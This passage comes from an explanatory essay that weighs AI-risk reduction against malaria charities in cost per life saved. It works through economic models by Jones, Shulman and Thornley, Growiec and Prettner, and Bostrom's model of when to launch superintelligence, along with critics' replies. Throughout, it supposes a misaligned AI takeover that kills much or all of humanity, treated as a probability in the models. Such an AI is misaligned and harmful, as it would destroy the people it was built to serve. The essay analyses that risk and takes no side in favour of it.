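| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 74% |

The 3% is for a child who is saved at two and dies at about four, gaining two of the 58 years. The 10% is a guess that allows for some delay before AI ends poverty. Dividing $4,000 by 0.74 gives about $5,400 per life.

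Almost the whole discount comes from the case in which AI goes well. The 0.2% seems to come from multiplying the student's mistaken 0.75% risk of catastrophe by the 28.7% chance that AGI arrives. Replacing the 0.75% with Samotsvety's 25% raises the chance of catastrophe to about 7% and lowers the chance of success to about 21.5%. The charity still keeps 74% of its value, because both outcomes remove nearly all of the donation's value.

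The guess of 10% matters much more. A donation is redundant only if AI would have prevented the same death. A net lasts about two years, so most of the deaths it prevents would have happened soon after it is delivered. Even a very capable AI might take longer than that to get a new treatment to every village, and a child who survived until then because of a net would benefit from the treatment too. If a donation keeps half its value when AI goes well, the total is 86% and the cost per life is $4,700.

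The student may also have been too generous in the third case, which gives a donation its full value even though a catastrophe could follow a few years later. A commenter on another forum post calculated that if extinction were certain to come in five years, a child would gain five years instead of 40, so the donation would lose seven eighths of its value. If the probability of extinction is 10%, the expected loss is a tenth of that, or about 9%.

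The student did not discount AI safety work for short timelines, arguing that the value of preventing a catastrophe doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. This is partly right, because people saved from an AI catastrophe can't then die in the same one, but they could die in a later one. Suppose a project prevents a disaster in 2030, and a separate danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone in 2032. There is then a 10% chance that the people the project saves gain only two years, like the child in the second case. An estimate of the fall in total risk over a century already excludes people who would die in another catastrophe in that period, but an estimate for one year or one type of disaster does not.

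AI safety work can also be redundant if other researchers or later AI systems would have solved the same problem in time. The student separately accounted for replacement by other people by counting only 30% of a newcomer's work. Anyone who discounts a charity's impact because progress would have saved the child anyway should discount safety work similarly.

The sooner a catastrophe would come, the more of the people alive today preventing it would save, and the more years of life each would gain. Short timelines therefore make preventing a catastrophe more valuable and charity less valuable, although they also leave less time for safety work to succeed. The student's discount changes the ranking only if AI safety work costs between $4,000 and $5,400 per life saved.

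### Whether present lives alone favour AI safety

When Lifland published his estimate of $375 per life for AI risk, GiveWell's figure was $4,500. He still thought it very unclear whether people who ignore future generations should work on existential risk, and warned readers not to take his rough numbers too seriously. Even if existential risk were usually the better choice for such people, he expected a substantial minority to do more good elsewhere because of their particular skills.

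Todd was more doubtful. He thought there was a good chance that GiveWell's charities save the lives of people alive today more cheaply than donations to reduce existential risk, given diminishing returns and the weak evidence behind the estimates. He therefore thought it was probably wrong to claim that people who care only about the near term should donate to reduce existential risk. But he also thought existential risk could be the top issue even counting only present lives, and that giving even moderate weight to future generations would put it ahead.

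Scott Alexander asked whether the comparison meant that effective altruists should put everything into AI risk until the easy gains were gone, and how anyone knew that they weren't gone already. In a separate exchange with Todd and Lifland about diminishing returns, Denkenberger wrote that his analyses had generally found that AI safety cost less than GiveWell's charities per life saved among people alive today, but only for about the first $3 billion.

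The doubling model can show when the advantage would end. Setting its cost per life equal to the charity's and solving for total spending gives:

Break-even total ≈ charity's cost per life × k × risk × living people

Here k is the factor from the earlier model. It is 0.074 if each doubling of spending removes 5% of the remaining risk and 0.0072 if each doubling removes 0.5%. The next table uses $4,000 per life and assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people.

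| Remaining risk | Each doubling removes 5% | Each doubling removes 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 billion | $12 billion |
| 0.38% | $9 billion | $0.9 billion |

Grant-makers will have spent about $3 billion by the end of 2026. At a 5% risk, the next dollar therefore saves more people alive today if it goes to AI safety than if it goes to the charity, for either value of k. At 0.38%, AI safety's advantage either lasts until about 2030 or has already ended, depending on k. If the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, all four totals are halved.

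Denkenberger and Todd could both be right, because Denkenberger's claim covered only the first $3 billion, while Todd expected total spending to reach tens or hundreds of billions.

### Small risks for everyone and larger risks for a few

All of these comparisons add up small chances of saving many people. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation) considers *contractualism*, the view that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. It asks the reader to imagine explaining to a desperately poor person why the money went to reducing existential risk instead, when their child may die as a result.

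On a contractualist view, each person's claim depends on what that person stands to gain or lose, and many small claims don't add up to a large one. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,200 expected lives. Bed nets for about 1.26 million Ugandan children would save the same number, but each child's risk of death would fall by 0.65 percentage points. That is 6,500 times as much as each person gains from the reduction in extinction risk, so a contractualist would choose the nets. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) argues that longtermism conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up small benefits across many people. The paper is about work for people in the far future, but the same doubts apply when billions of living people each gain very little.

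A commenter replied that the nets also give each user only a small benefit. They used a malaria death rate of under 0.3% a year and two years of protection to calculate that a net lowers its user's risk of death by at most about 0.6 percentage points. That rate is too low for small children in the worst-affected places (GiveWell uses 0.88% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but the commenter also assumed that nets prevent every malaria death, when they prevent only about half. The two errors roughly cancel, and GiveWell's inputs give a reduction of 0.65 points in Uganda and about 0.7 in the Congo, where nets stay in good condition for only about 18 months.

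A programme that lowered everyone's risk from AI by more than 0.7 percentage points would therefore benefit each person more than a net benefits a Congolese child. At the prices derived from the 80,000 Hours estimate, this would cost $2 billion to $21 billion. A donor with $100,000 can't fund that. The money would employ no more than about two people for a year, and most organisations working on existential risk could probably employ less than one person with it. The contractualist answer then depends on whether we judge the donor's gift alone or as part of everything that large funders spend. That question doesn't arise when we add up expected lives.

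One defender of the argument agreed that these were the right numbers to compare, but was pessimistic about reducing AI risk and expected the nets to do better. Some people also gain far more than average from malaria prevention. Someone with a weak immune system might have a 30% chance of catching malaria in a year and a 50% chance of dying if they caught it, so full protection would lower their risk of dying from malaria that year by 15 percentage points. Few people who work on AI think any available budget could reduce AI risk by that much.

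Other critics objected to judging people's claims by their chances in advance. If each of 330 million nets has an independent 0.3% chance of preventing a death, the nets will almost certainly save more than 980,000 people. But a contractualist who compares only individual chances would give up all the nets to save one person facing certain death. Another reader thought that a society of contractualists would struggle to act on climate change or prevent a war between great powers, because each person's contribution makes little difference. The argument's author expected most readers to be sceptical of contractualism, and concluded only that anyone who gives such views some weight probably shouldn't put all their resources into reducing existential risk.

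## How much spending the lives at stake would justify

A donor with a fixed sum asks where it will save the most lives. Governments more often ask whether a safety measure is worth its cost, which requires putting a monetary value on a life. Economists who study AI risk take such a value as given and calculate how much to spend on reducing the risk.

### The value of a statistical life

The usual price put on saving a life is the *value of a statistical life*, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. They ask people directly, or look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work and what customers spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley cite the US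 Department of Transportation's 2021 figure of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Jones multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe and gets $100,000 per person. US output is about $85,000 per person a year, so removing the risk would be worth more than a year's output. The $100,000 is a single sum that covers all the years a person has left. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output.

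Jones compares these amounts with the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Giving up that much also didn't remove the risk, since 1.3 million Americans died. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

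The $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. It is also an extrapolation, because the value of a statistical life is estimated from risks of around one in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one. Jones's model accounts for both problems.

### Jones's model

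In the model, a single catastrophe may happen at the end of a period of T years, and people decide how much to spend on preventing it before then. If each of N people spends x, the probability of extinction is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. As spending grows without limit, the last term shrinks to zero and a risk of (1 − φ)δ₀ remains.

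Money spent on safety is money people can't consume. At the best level of spending:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the well-being that people lose by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by V, the value of the rest of their lives, and by a discount factor β. When spending is below the best level, another dollar does more good if it goes to safety than if it is consumed. Losing a dollar hurts more as people give up more consumption. In Jones's version, someone who has lost half their consumption suffers four times as much from losing another dollar as they would have at the start.

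The March 2025 draft assumes that the starting risk is 1%, that spending can remove up to half of it, and that the period lasts ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. The draft values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Jones reduces this to about 120 years because people would be older by the time a catastrophe happened and because he discounts the future by 1% a year. With these inputs, the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The next table shows how changing one input affects this result.

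| Inputs | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Catastrophe comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

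Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the starting risk from a range of 0% to 2% and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in nearly all the rest.

Zero is the right answer when even the first dollar does more good as consumption. In the model this happens when:

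ξ × T × value of the removable risk < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and the value of the removable risk is in years of GDP. At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls below 1 if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if either the removable share or ξ is a fifth as large.

### Years and decades

Spending 15.8% of output a year is hard to reconcile with the value of life in the same draft. Ten years of it would cost about 1.6 years of output, or $134,000 per person, while Jones values eliminating all of the removable risk at only 0.6 of one year's output. The spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to each person at $10 million per life.

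The cause seems to be mixed units. Jones treats the spending as a share of ten years' output when he calculates how much risk it removes. But when he weighs its cost, he compares the same share with a value of life measured in units of one year's consumption, which makes the cost ten times too low.

Correcting this has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. The best level of spending at a 1% risk becomes zero, which is what Jones gives for a 0.1% risk. Spending 8.3% of GDP would be right for a starting risk of 5% instead of 0.5%, and spending 15.8% would be right for a risk of 10%. With the other inputs unchanged, no spending is justified unless the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones's slides from August 2025 use the same inputs as the draft and give the same simulation results.

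The corrected answer is zero mainly because Jones assumes that money reduces risk very little. Under Jones's assumption, spending a year of US GDP, about $30 trillion, would remove 25 basis points of risk, at a cost of $1.2 trillion per basis point. Published estimates of the cost of reducing AI risk range from about $2 million to $10 billion per basis point. Removing one basis point of extinction risk would save an expected 33,000 of the 330 million people in the US, worth $330 billion at $10 million per life. The spending is therefore easily justified at any of the published costs, but not at Jones's.

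### The value of life in the doubling model

Jones's curve also leaves out the large early gains that a small field might offer, which the doubling model used earlier for donations includes. Replacing the charity's cost per life in that model with the value of a statistical life gives the total that a government should spend:

Best total ≈ value of a life × k × remaining risk × people counted

The next table counts only the 330 million people in the US, with each life valued at $10 million. It starts from the $3 billion that grant-makers will have spent by the end of 2026 and spreads the new spending over ten years.

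| Starting risk of extinction | Each doubling removes 0.5% | Each doubling removes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $23 billion a year (0.08% of GDP) | $150 billion a year (0.5%) |
| 5% | $110 billion a year (0.4%) | $690 billion a year (2.3%) |

Discounting as Jones does would lower these amounts by about a third, but the smallest would still be about eight times the $1.85 billion that grant-makers expect to give in 2026.

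In the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, puts that at more than $310 billion a year and quotes him saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The doubling model supports that claim, but only one of the four amounts in the table reaches 1% of GDP. In his slides, Jones calls $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. Spending that much every year for ten years would have to reduce the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to be worth its cost to Americans.

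Nobody knows whether the doubling model would still hold if spending grew several hundredfold. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (factors of ten), a forum post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk reduction per dollar Jones had assumed. The commenter thought that reducing AI risk is hard, and pointed out that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. For these reasons, the commenter would be very worried about suddenly spending $100 billion a year. The lives at stake could justify a budget of that size only if someone could find useful ways to spend it.

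### What people would pay to remove the risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) estimates what share of consumption humanity would give up every year, forever, to be certain of surviving an AI takeover. In the paper's main example, humanity would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The share is at least 12% for a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later, across all the growth and discount rates tested. It can be as low as 0.2% for a much smaller risk that builds up gradually.

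They present the second case as matching the very low risk estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses the danger. But the probabilities in that case assume that AI has already taken over, and their own illustration of LeCun's view gives a takeover a 0.5% chance. When that chance is included, the same method justifies spending as little as 0.06% of consumption a year, instead of 12%. For the US, that would still be about $12 billion.

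These results include people not yet born, because the calculation has no end date. Excluding them changes the results less than one might expect, because people pay only while they are alive. If consumption stayed at today's level, avoiding an immediate 1% risk would be worth giving up about 10% of consumption each year, however long people lived.

The 10% comes from the value Growiec and Prettner place on a year of life, which their results imply is about 10.8 times a year's consumption. Jones's $10 million, spread over 40 years, is about 4.5 times a year's consumption, which would lower the 10% to a little over 4%. The higher value depends on the minimum consumption that makes life worth living. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times this minimum, which puts it at about a dollar a year. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the 10% would fall to about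 4%.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They may be right, but they estimate only what removing the risk is worth, not how much risk a given sum would remove, so their percentages are not spending targets.

### A cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley consider measures the US government could take against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including better protective equipment, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

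This estimate uses deliberately unfavourable inputs. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the measures pass the cost-benefit test even if benefits to everyone else are ignored.

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the least certain input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With their unfavourable inputs, a reduction of less than about 0.08 points would not be worth $400 billion to Americans alive today.

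AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the effect of the AI measures separately. With the same inputs, the benefit to Americans alive today would justify spending $10 billion if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by a fifth of a basis point.

### Worth buying, and the best buy

Shulman and Thornley's measures cost up to $2.2 million for each American life saved. Counting everyone in the world, the measures save about 5 million lives at $80,000 each, 20 times the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities. One can therefore object that passing a cost-benefit test that values a life at $7 million or $10 million proves very little, because the same money could save far more people elsewhere.

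Economists use models like Jones's to find out whether spending is worthwhile, which doesn't require it to be the best use of the money. In Jones's model, people pay for safety by consuming less. If a family buys a smoke alarm instead of a restaurant meal, the alarm can be well worth its price even though a malaria net would do more good. But a donor who has set aside a fixed sum to save lives has to compare the alarm with the net.

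The two questions can have different answers for the same project. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone. Removing one basis point of risk is worth up to $330 billion to a US government that counts only its own people at $10 million each, but only $3.3 billion to a donor who counts all 8.2 billion people and could save lives through a charity for $4,000 each. At Greaves and MacAskill's price of $10 billion per basis point, work on AI risk is a bargain for the government but a poor choice for the donor. At the $30 million to $300 million per basis point derived from the 80,000 Hours estimate, it is a good choice for both.

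Governments also have cheaper ways to save their own citizens. Analysts in the US often judge medical treatments against a threshold of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, which is much stricter than the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley think this threshold is out of date and has no principled basis. With a threshold of $100,000, they value a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk at about $412 billion, barely more than the measures cost. At $50,000, the full set of measures would not be worth its cost, although they believe many of the individual measures would be.

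In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) says the paper's main conclusion seems "incontrovertible" but points out that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. Only 4% of the people protected by a fall in extinction risk live in the US, and every government has a reason to let others pay. Shulman and Thornley consider a project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the US alone but would be worth funding for a group of countries that shared the cost.

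## Delaying a catastrophe compared with preventing it

The estimates so far assume that successful work on AI risk prevents a catastrophe, but some work may only delay one. Slowing AI development could also make a catastrophe less likely by giving researchers more time, but it would delay any cures that AI might bring. Counting lives and counting life-years give very different values for these effects.

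### A year's postponement

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people this year. Removing that risk saves 820 million lives in expectation. People alive today have about 48 years left on average, so it also saves about 39 billion life-years. Now suppose that a policy moves the danger to next year and leaves its probability at 10%. If the catastrophe happens, it kills people who would otherwise have died in it a year earlier, so in a strict count the policy saves no lives. But it gives everyone a 10% chance of one more year:

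Expected life-years gained = 8.2 billion × 0.1 × 1 = 820 million

At 40 years per life, a round figure common in these estimates, that equals about 20 million lives, or a fortieth of what full prevention would save.

| Effect of the work | Expected lives saved | Expected life-years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents the catastrophe | 820 million | 39 billion |
| Postpones it by one year, same probability | 0 | 0.8 billion |
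| Postpones it by 30 years, same probability | 0 | 21 billion |
| Postpones AI by one year and lowers the risk to 9% | 81 million | 4.6 billion |

The last row leaves out any deaths that AI would have prevented during the year.

Counting only deaths from the catastrophe can overstate how many lives a delay saves. About 62 million people die in an ordinary year. If the catastrophe came a year later, it would kill an expected 6.2 million fewer of the people alive today, but only because they would already have died of other causes.

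A long delay is nearly as good as prevention. By the UN survival figures, a 30-year delay gains more than half of the life-years that prevention would, and a 50-year delay gains about four fifths. Everyone dies eventually, so saving a life also only delays death, by 48 years on average. If we count lives saved, a one-year delay and a 50-year delay both score zero, so life-years are the better unit for any policy that delays a catastrophe.

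### What one day is worth

*How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that value in charitable donations. Its author, who was not a longtermist, was comparing a career influencing AI timelines with one influencing large amounts of capital. The post assumes that $300 million in donations to GiveWell's charities would save about 30,000 lives, which is very roughly $0.50 per day of life. With a 10% risk of extinction and a population rounded up to 10 billion, a day's delay gains a billion life-days, worth about $500 million in donations.

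With 8.2 billion people, the day's delay is worth $410 million. This value also depends on which GiveWell figure is used for the cost of saving a life. If a charity saves a child for $4,000 and the child lives another 58 years, a day of life costs about $0.19 and the delay is worth about $155 million. If saving a life with an extra donation costs $11,000, as it may, the delay is worth about $430 million.

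The fullest reply accepted the method but doubted that anyone could use the result, because no existing project could turn $500 million into a day's delay. The person replying suspected that many projects could buy a day for much less, but thought that somebody would first have to start them, and that they couldn't absorb as much money as health charities can. They added that a day of life costs $0.50 only through the cheapest charities, while people in rich countries routinely spend thousands of dollars on healthcare to live a day longer. If donors could buy many days of delay at $500 million each, they would run out of money, and the price they were willing to pay would have to change.

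Another reader stressed that the post was about delaying extinction by a day, not preventing it, and objected that its original title made poverty charities look trivial. The author changed the title. This reader put the chance of AI doom at 5–10%, worked on AI safety tools and badly wanted to slow AI down, but still gave money to GiveWell's charities because of uncertainty about the alternatives.

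The $500 million is only a break-even price. A day's delay at a 10% risk saves about as many life-years as removing six microdooms of extinction risk. At the $30 million to $300 million per basis point derived from the 80,000 Hours estimate, removing six microdooms costs between $2 million and $18 million. If those prices are right, funding safety research is a better use of money than paying hundreds of millions of dollars for a day's delay.

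### Deaths during a delay

According to the post, any loss from waiting longer for a better life after AGI is negligible next to the risk of dying. But AI that went well might also prevent deaths. About 170,000 people die each day. If successful AI would end those deaths, and has a 90% chance of success, a day's delay would lead to an expected 153,000 preventable deaths. Postponing the catastrophe by a day gains an expected 2.2 million life-years, so the delay does more harm than good if those 153,000 people would each have gained more than about 15 years.

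A delay is easier to justify if it also makes AI safer. In a year, about 62 million people die, or 0.76% of the world's population. If AI would have saved all of them, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many people as it costs. If AI would have saved half of them, 0.38 points is enough. The exact figure is a little lower because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway:

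Break-even fall in risk = share of deaths AI would prevent × 0.76% × (1 − remaining risk)

The table assumes that AI would prevent every death.

| Starting risk | Fall needed to justify a year's delay | As a share of the starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | more than the whole risk | – |
| 3% | 0.74 points | 25% |
| 10% | 0.69 points | 7% |
| 25% | 0.57 points | 2% |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "an extra year or two". A two-year delay would need to lower the risk by roughly twice as much as the table shows. If it lowered the risk from 10% to 7%, it would save 131 million lives. Launching at once would kill an expected 820 million people. With the delay, 124 million would die before the launch and an expected 565 million would die from it, for a total of 689 million. But someone who agrees with the superforecasters' estimate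 of 0.38% could not justify even a one-year delay on these assumptions, because removing the whole risk would save only 31 million people, half as many as would die during that year.

Treatments developed with AI would take time to reach people, since they need trials, factories and clinics, but delaying AI by a year would still delay them by a year. If a cure would have taken ten years to reach everyone, it would take eleven, and another year's worth of people would die without it. The number of deaths caused by a delay therefore depends less on how fast treatments spread than on the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent.

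The ages of the people who die matter more, because most of those who die during a delay would be old, while a catastrophe would kill people of every age. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, preventing a death might add ten years of life, compared with the 48 that an average person would lose in a catastrophe. Measured in life-years, a year's delay would then break even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 0.16 percentage points, instead of 0.76. If AI reversed ageing, old people would gain as much as anyone, and counting lives would be about right again.

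Waiting has another disadvantage if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could protect humanity from other threats. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of deploying such a system with the risk of facing bioweapons, nuclear weapons or malicious AI without it. If those threats had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about another 0.1 percentage points to offset this added risk.

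People who also care about future generations would usually accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. In a LessWrong discussion about the right trade-off, one participant proposed a year's delay for each 0.1 percentage point reduction in existential risk. That figure allowed for the chance that an outside shock would leave worse people in charge of AI. Without that allowance, the same participant would have accepted a year's delay for a reduction of only 0.002 percentage points.

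### Bostrom's case for an early launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for arguing that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent so many future people from existing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead considers only people alive today and asks when they should want superintelligence. He compares their situation to that of a patient with heart disease who will die without surgery and might die during it. He thinks this comparison is better than the common one with Russian roulette.

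His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

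This holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. At a 10% risk, an extra four and a half years would be enough.

Bostrom notes that the risk in the formula can also stand for the expected share of people killed, so the acceptable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97%, and plausibly 100%. This holds only if survivors of a hostile takeover also receive long lives, which assumes much more than that the AI spares them.

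The 97% limit applies only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence. When waiting makes AI safer, the better question is how long to wait. In the second model, people have a constant yearly risk of death m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The risk of extinction starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. Expected years of life for a launch after t years are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

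The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. The best delay is:

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the expression is then 1.07 and the best delay is 0.67 years, or eight months. The next table gives some of Bostrom's results.

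| Yearly relative fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

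The figure of 31.4 years comes from the formula. The forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years in its place, apparently repeated by mistake from the column to the left.

The longest delays occur when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait removes most of it, and if it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait for very little reduction in risk. In the table, an immediate launch is best at a 95% risk when safety research makes no progress, because waiting would leave the odds the same, with fewer people alive to benefit if the launch succeeded.

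### How fast people die while waiting

These delays are too short for the population as a whole, because the model has people dying much too early. A constant risk of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, gives an average of 40 remaining years, but it also implies that 22% of today's people will die within ten years, compared with 8% in the UN projections. The actual death rate is 0.76% a year, and among today's people it rises to a little over 1% after 15 years as they get older.

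With the rates implied by the UN figures, and everything else in the model unchanged, waiting is much more attractive:

| Starting risk | Yearly relative fall | Best delay, Bostrom's formula | Best delay, UN death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | about 2 years |
| 10% | 10% | none | about 4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 9–10 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | about 11 years |
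| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 16–17 years |

The biggest changes are at the moderate risks that many AI researchers estimate. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by one percentage point. That is more than the 0.69 points needed at actual death rates, but less than half of the 2.2 points needed at the rates Bostrom assumes.

The average also hides large differences between people. Bostrom writes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a very dangerous launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country would lose almost nothing by waiting a year, since their yearly risk of death is already about as low as Bostrom expects superintelligence to make it. Almost any progress on safety would make that wait worthwhile.

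### A short pause at the end

Several additions to the model change the best delay. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before makes people less willing to gamble on very long lives. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, this changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after AI would be twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch now.

Bostrom's practical advice depends more on when safety research would make progress. He expects a burst of rapid progress once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the system itself instead of only its weaker predecessors, and could use it to speed up their work. Diminishing returns would follow. A month's pause during the burst would therefore remove more risk than a month's pause now. He often finds that the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait for months or a few years before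 deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Amodei's slowdown of a year or two is about as long as many of the pauses in this version of the model. Whether it would achieve as much depends on how close AGI is when it begins and whether anyone can keep it short. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or secret military projects, faster chips could build up and lead to a more sudden jump when the pause ended, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks the least risky kind of pause is one where the leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months long.

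### Objections to the paper

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that restricting the analysis to present people lets Bostrom deny that he is recommending anything, although readers will take the paper as an argument for haste. He also thinks that most people's preferences are nothing like those used in the model. If people were asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects that most would find the question absurd and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom does not mention consent.

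Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website. As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather speed up other ways of finding cures.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only present people. He thought this could be one part of a more plausible view, and so was worth working out separately, as several of his earlier papers had worked out what follows from counting everyone who might ever live. He added that governments usually count even fewer people than his paper does, because they care relatively little about foreigners. A critic answered that governments do plan for the unborn, for example when they store nuclear waste for hundreds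 of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Even modest concern for future people changes the results a great deal. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula sets the launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. One commenter asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In this example, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 16%.

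The same commenter pointed out that, for people alive today, a 97% chance that everyone dies has the same expected death toll as killing 97% of them for certain. Under the model, the deaths of 97% of humanity would therefore be acceptable if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find horrifying. For anyone who cares even slightly about the future, the gamble is worse than the certain deaths, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing part of the population and allowing a technology to develop, and noted that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The commenter's comparison also applies to calculations that favour work on AI risk, because they add up expected lives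 in the same way.

The commenter also suspected that the model could never favor a launch. If the best wait is three years today, it might still be three years when someone reruns the model next year. In Bostrom's version, the risk falls during that year, so the best wait becomes a year shorter. With real death rates, the objection is partly right. Births keep the population young, so someone who keeps updating the list of people who count will wait longer than someone who counts only the people alive at the start. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait is about 11 years instead of nine or ten.

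Several readers objected that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does consider this, and calculates that if death rates fell sharply for other reasons, the best delays would be longer, in some cases much longer. A reader complained that he models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a fall in death rates is. Bostrom answered that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

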